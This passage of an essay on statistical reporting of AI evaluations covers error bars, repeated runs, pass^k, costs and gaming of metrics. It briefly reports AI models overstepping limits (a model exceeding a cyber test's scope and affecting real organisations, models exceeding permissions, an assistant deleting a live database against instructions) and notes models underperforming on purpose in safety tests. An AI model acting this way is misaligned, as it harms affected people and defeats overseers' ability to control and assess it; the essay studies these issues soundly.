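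Government testers also repeat their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

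The behaviour appeared in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, so a single run would have missed it about four times in five. Even with 43 runs, the 95 percent Wilson interval is wide, at 11 to 35 percent. These figures measure how often the model misbehaved during a capability test, not how often it succeeded at the challenge.

Rare incidents can also change a developer's overall conclusion. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. The same assessment found that the two models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic had released. Such a comparison is sound only if each model gets the same number of attempts, since more attempts alone can raise System G's score from 2 to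 87 percent.

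## What should an evaluation report state besides the average?

A developer who runs every task ten times already has the data for most of the figures that an average leaves out. The results show which tasks the system always fails and which it sometimes fails, and the run logs show what went wrong. Developers differ in how much of this they report, and even a single document can report more for some benchmarks than for others.

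### What developers publish now

AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a document describing how they tested it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, most capability scores are averages over five attempts per task at the default sampling settings. A few benchmarks use more attempts, such as 16 for a set of physics problems.

The entry for FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 34 engineering and research tasks, comes closest to a full report. The strongest models often work on one task for close to 20 hours. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's median task score was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for Claude Fable 5, and that 38 percent of Fable 5.1's attempts scored above 0.8. The entry includes the share of attempts that failed outright, which was 5 percent for Fable 5.1, 6 percent for Claude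 Opus 5 and 8 percent for Fable 5. With five attempts at each of 34 tasks, the gap between 5 and 6 percent is only about two attempts, too small to show which of those two models fails less often.

Anthropic reports two scores for the same attempts at the Legal Agent Benchmark. Each task asks for a legal document that meets a list of requirements, with a median of 56 per task. Fable 5.1 met 90.8 percent of the requirements but met all of them on only 19.1 percent of tasks. A law firm that wants to send the document out unchecked needs the lower figure. Comparing the two scores also shows that the missed requirements are concentrated in some tasks. If each requirement had an independent 90.8 percent chance of being met, a task with 56 requirements would pass less than 1 percent of the time.

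Anthropic is also fairly open about how much the setup affects scores. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1 percent when it received the documents as extracted text. Databricks, the company behind the benchmark, got 57.9 percent from Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, when it read them as images. This 9-point gap is larger than any difference between repeated runs in the SWE-bench experiment. On DRACO, a test of research reports, changing the grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stays the same. An error bar based only on repeated runs leaves out both effects.

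Anthropic does not report the spread across paraphrases or the worst run for either FrontierSWE or Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

Research papers often report less than this. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16 percent included any statistical test, a figure Arawjo (2026) cites in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistical literature on AI testing, concludes that the tools already exist but that researchers have adopted them unevenly.

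### What an error bar needs beside it

Readers need to know how a tester calculated an error bar, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the related Terminal-Bench-Science show. Anthropic made 10 to 15 attempts per task on both. It reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research. Anthropic explains that a model typically solves two thirds of the science tasks either at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

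That makes sense for the science benchmark, but the small error on Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably has another cause. Treating every attempt as independent gives a standard error of 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, which made 660 attempts, and 1.6 points for each of the other three models, which made 990, matching the published range. A calculation from the task averages would give such small numbers only if all 66 tasks were about equally hard. If they differ as much as the science tasks do, the standard error is about 4 points. In that case, Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 looks much less certain, unless a task-by-task comparison supports it.

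Arawjo found a similar gap in the labels on Anthropic's charts. One note gave the source of the error bars, "bootstrap sampling within problems", but not the quantity they showed or the confidence level. Resampling within problems measures only run-to-run variation, so System B would get an error bar of zero.

Where the developers' charts that Arawjo looked at had error bars, most showed one standard error on each side of the score. Such a bar has about a 68 percent chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does. Arawjo recommends labelled 95 percent intervals and found them only in METR's work on time horizons. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 now also has them on several charts, including those for chart reading and computer-aided design.

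A plus-or-minus sign alone can mean either a standard error or a 95 percent interval. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5*, an outside evaluator's page of results, includes a score of 95.00 ± 2.19. The 2.19 could be the standard error from 100 pass/fail tasks or the half-width of a 95 percent interval from about 380 tasks.

Even when error bars are clearly labeled, readers can go wrong by checking whether they overlap. Suppose two models have equal standard errors and independent results. If their bars of one standard error just touch, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 16 percent of the time between equally good models. If their 95 percent intervals just touch, the probability is only 0.6 percent, so the difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap slightly. A report that compares two models should therefore give an interval for the difference between their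 scores.

A report should state the number of attempts behind each score, especially a score of zero. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond what they have permission to do. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model without its production safeguards did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. By the rule of three, zero in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 6 percent, and zero in 3,000 with a rate as high as 0.1 percent. Either would be a clear improvement over 48 percent, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised on its servers.

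Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to explain that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. In Fortune (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised the same card for giving almost no details of an internal test for made-up facts, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate an error bar.

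Launch announcements also describe individual successes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours. This is strong evidence of what the model can do. To judge how often it can do such things, a reader needs the number of attempts, because a single success is compatible with either a high or a low success rate.

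### What investors get to see

In the United States, Form N-1A sets out what a mutual fund's prospectus must show alongside its average returns. The fund has to show its return for each of the last ten calendar years in a bar chart, or for as many years as it has existed, and state its best and worst quarter in that period. It also has to include a table comparing its average annual returns with those of a broad market index.

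This would help an investor choose between Funds 3 and 4 only if the chart happened to include a crash. Fund 3, which crashes one year in ten, has a 35 percent chance of getting through a decade without a loss, and its chart would then show ten identical gains of 16 percent. The worst quarter also depends on how many quarters are counted, just as an AI system's worst run depends on how many runs are done. The prospectus reduces this problem by using the same ten years for every fund old enough to have them. AI testers could similarly agree on a number of runs.

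The European Union requires a key information document for investment products sold to the public. The document gives the product a risk class from 1 to 7 and shows how much money an investor might get back in four scenarios, labelled stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable. The scenarios are probably the better model for AI, because they show a bad outcome in units the reader cares about. A report on an office system might give the hours of repair work in an ordinary month and in a bad one. A single risk class would be harder to apply to AI, because Systems A and B could fall in the same class even though they suit different work.

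A required reporting format is more useful for AI systems than for funds, because a developer can repeat a bad benchmark run and publish only the better one, while a fund can't repeat a bad year. Fortune reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores around the model's launch, and that some experts wondered whether the company had re-run tests under different conditions. That is only a suspicion, and a developer can have good reasons to correct a score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three runs is on average 1.3 points above the true mean, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above it. Requiring developers to report every completed run would remove this advantage.

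Official guidance for AI is less specific than the rules for funds. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks for evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling helps prevent companies from picking flattering examples, but five samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens in 2 percent of runs.

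The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2026 guidance on statistical models distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. The error bars for the two can differ widely, as they do for System B. A report can give either set of error bars, as long as it makes clear which.

### Matching the figures to the decision

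No one needs every measure for every purpose. The table lists the ones that matter most for three common decisions.

| Decision | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Which of two models is better? | Difference in mean score on the same tasks, with a 95 percent interval and the number of runs |
| Can the system work without supervision? | pass^k, the share of runs above a fixed threshold, and the frequency and severity of damage |
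| Could the system help an attacker? | pass@k for a realistic number of attempts, the best result, and the effort put into getting it |

For comparing models, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times independently and calculating before the test how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference. Calculating this beforehand matters because a tester who keeps adding runs until one model is ahead by a significant margin will eventually get that result by luck, even if the two models are identical.

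They also recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k, which they call optimistic and pessimistic bounds. In their own simple scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of problems on a single attempt, 76.2 percent at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 49.1 percent in all five (pass^5). Someone choosing between two models for ordinary use usually needs only the single-attempt figure. The other two matter when people will repeat or retry the same task.

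In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) sensibly recommends choosing the measure whose definition of failure resembles the way people will use the system. The definition of success matters just as much. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work every time, but an independent check accepted only 44 percent of it.

Pass^k doesn't show how much harm a failure could do, so a report on an unsupervised system also has to describe what happened when the system failed. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

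Other industries set a limit on serious failures in advance. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without an accident to establish that rate from testing alone. Few uses of AI need a target that strict. But a company that sets its own limit before the test, such as one wrongly deleted record in 10,000 requests, can calculate that it needs 30,000 runs without a failure. If that is too many, it can add backups or require human approval instead.

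The count of serious failures also depends on the grader that looks for them. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 results are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of these, so if the grader misses one, its measured detection rate drops from 100 to 50 percent. To measure the grader's reliability, a tester has to check it on many more known failures than a random sample contains.

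A report should include conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the worst-scoring fraction of runs, when runs earn partial credit. The tester should choose that fraction before seeing the results and state it next to the CVaR. A threshold rate, the share of runs that reach a set score, is easier to explain and works with an ordinary confidence interval for proportions. But it ignores how far the other runs fell short, so a report on an expensive process may need both measures.

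For dangerous capabilities, a low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model) and on whether the model might underperform on purpose. More runs don't solve the second problem, because a model that holds back in every run will look consistently harmless.

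Results for each task and run are useful for all three decisions because a reader can calculate any of the other measures from them. Anthropic could publish a table of its 10 to 15 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task without any new runs. The table can use task numbers and leave out the questions, which addresses benchmark owners' occasional objection that publication lets developers train on the test. For dangerous capabilities, even a list of which tasks a model solved could help an attacker, so a developer might give it only to a government tester.

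### A sample report

Suppose a tester runs Systems A, B and C ten times on the same 100 tasks. The table shows the expected results. For the row on damage, assume the tester read the records of all 1,000 attempts by each system and found nothing worse than work that someone had to redo.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95 percent interval, for similar new tasks | ±2.5 points | ±7.8 points | ±5.2 points |
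| Tasks passed in all ten runs | 11 | 80 | 60 |
| Tasks passed in some runs | 89 | 0 | 40 |
| Tasks passed in no run | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% | 60% |
| Tasks with lasting damage in any run | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Change in score under other wordings | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The table would fit on half a page, and a buyer can learn from it that System A succeeds on all eight repeats of a task only about one time in six and that there are 20 tasks System B can't do. The tester should attach a list of those 20 tasks and note anything they have in common.

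The row on damage counts tasks instead of attempts because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent evidence. If all 1,000 attempts were independent and none did damage, the upper limit on the damage rate would be 0.3 percent. But if a system does damage only on certain kinds of task, and the benchmark includes none of them, running each task ten times won't reveal the problem. With 100 tasks, a tester can't rule out that up to about 3 percent of similar tasks would lead to damage within ten runs.

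The last row should be included even though it has no numbers. Without it, a reader could easily assume that the 95 percent interval also covers changes in wording.

### What it would cost

The cost of repeated testing depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the cost of running that model at its highest setting at $26.54 per task on the company's own set of benchmarks, with an average time of 44 minutes. It was the most expensive of the 73 models compared, so a budget based on it is close to the upper end for tasks of this kind. At that rate, running a benchmark of 100 such tasks once would cost $2,654, and running it ten times would cost $26,540.

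| Plan | Attempts per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | $2,654 |
| Ten runs of the original wording | 10 | $26,540 |
| Two runs each of the original and five paraphrases | 12 | $31,848 |
| Ten runs of the original and one of each paraphrase | 15 | $39,810 |
| Ten runs each of the original and five paraphrases | 60 | $159,240 |

Ten runs of all six wordings would take about 4,400 hours one after another, or 44 hours with 100 running at once. People also have to check that each paraphrase means the same as the original, which takes about 42 hours for 500 paraphrases at five minutes each.

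The plan with two runs of each wording is probably the best value for a general report. It costs a fifth as much as the full plan and separates the effect of wording from chance, because the tester can compare two runs of the same wording with two runs of different wordings. Two runs per wording give little information about any single task, but 100 tasks provide 600 pairs. A company that needs pass^8 for the exact wording it will use should spend the money on ten runs of that wording.

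Detecting small differences between models can be very expensive. On a benchmark of 500 problems, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36 runs of each system when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. At $26.54 per attempt, those runs cost about $478,000 per system. Most testers would do better to report that they couldn't tell the two models apart.

For a large AI company, any of the plans in the table costs little compared with developing the model. Cost is a more serious objection for universities and small companies, although cheaper models help a great deal. Bjarnason and colleagues, who work at a technical university in Stockholm, used 25.6 billion tokens over 60,000 attempts, and ran two of their three models on equipment they controlled. If journals or regulators demanded ten runs of everything, such groups might have to stop testing the most expensive models. A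 requirement to state the number of runs, even if it is one, wouldn't have that effect.

### How a developer could make the figures look better

A developer who writes the paraphrases can pick the ones on which its own model scores well. Suppose the score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer who tries 20 paraphrases and publishes the best five raises the average by about 2.4 points, and the spread between those five will also be much smaller than the spread between all 20. An outside tester could prevent this by writing the paraphrases, or drawing them from real requests, and fixing the list before testing any model. Real requests also include the mistakes and half-sentences that language models tend to remove when they write paraphrases.

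Measures of consistency are easy to game too. A developer could have System A save its first result for each task and return it whenever the task comes up again. Its mean score would stay at 80 percent, but its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 1 and its pass^8 from 17 to 80 percent. System A would be no better at any task, and retrying would no longer help users, because it would return the same wrong result. Like System B, it would always fail the same tasks, but chance would determine which ones. Testers can guard against this by clearing all stored results between runs and by rewording the tasks so that saved answers don't match the new requests.

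Some measures of spread also count good surprises against a system. Rabanser and colleagues measure how steady an agent's use of resources is by dividing the standard deviation of, for example, its cost by the mean cost, and then converting the result to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{resource consistency} = e^{-\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean}}.$$

When there are several resources, the ratios of standard deviation to mean are averaged before the score is calculated. Suppose one agent costs $1 in nine runs and $0.10 in the tenth, while another costs $1 in nine runs and $1.90 in the tenth. Both have a standard deviation of $0.27, but the first agent has a lower mean and so a higher ratio. It scores 0.74, worse than the second agent's 0.78, even though its unusual run was cheaper.

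That may be acceptable to an accountant who wants to predict the monthly bill exactly. Most buyers would rather know how often a run costs more than a set limit, such as $1.50. The first agent never exceeds that limit, and the second does in one run out of ten. Rabanser and colleagues similarly consider it valuable for an agent's actions to match closely from run to run where auditors have to follow the process, but less desirable in creative work.
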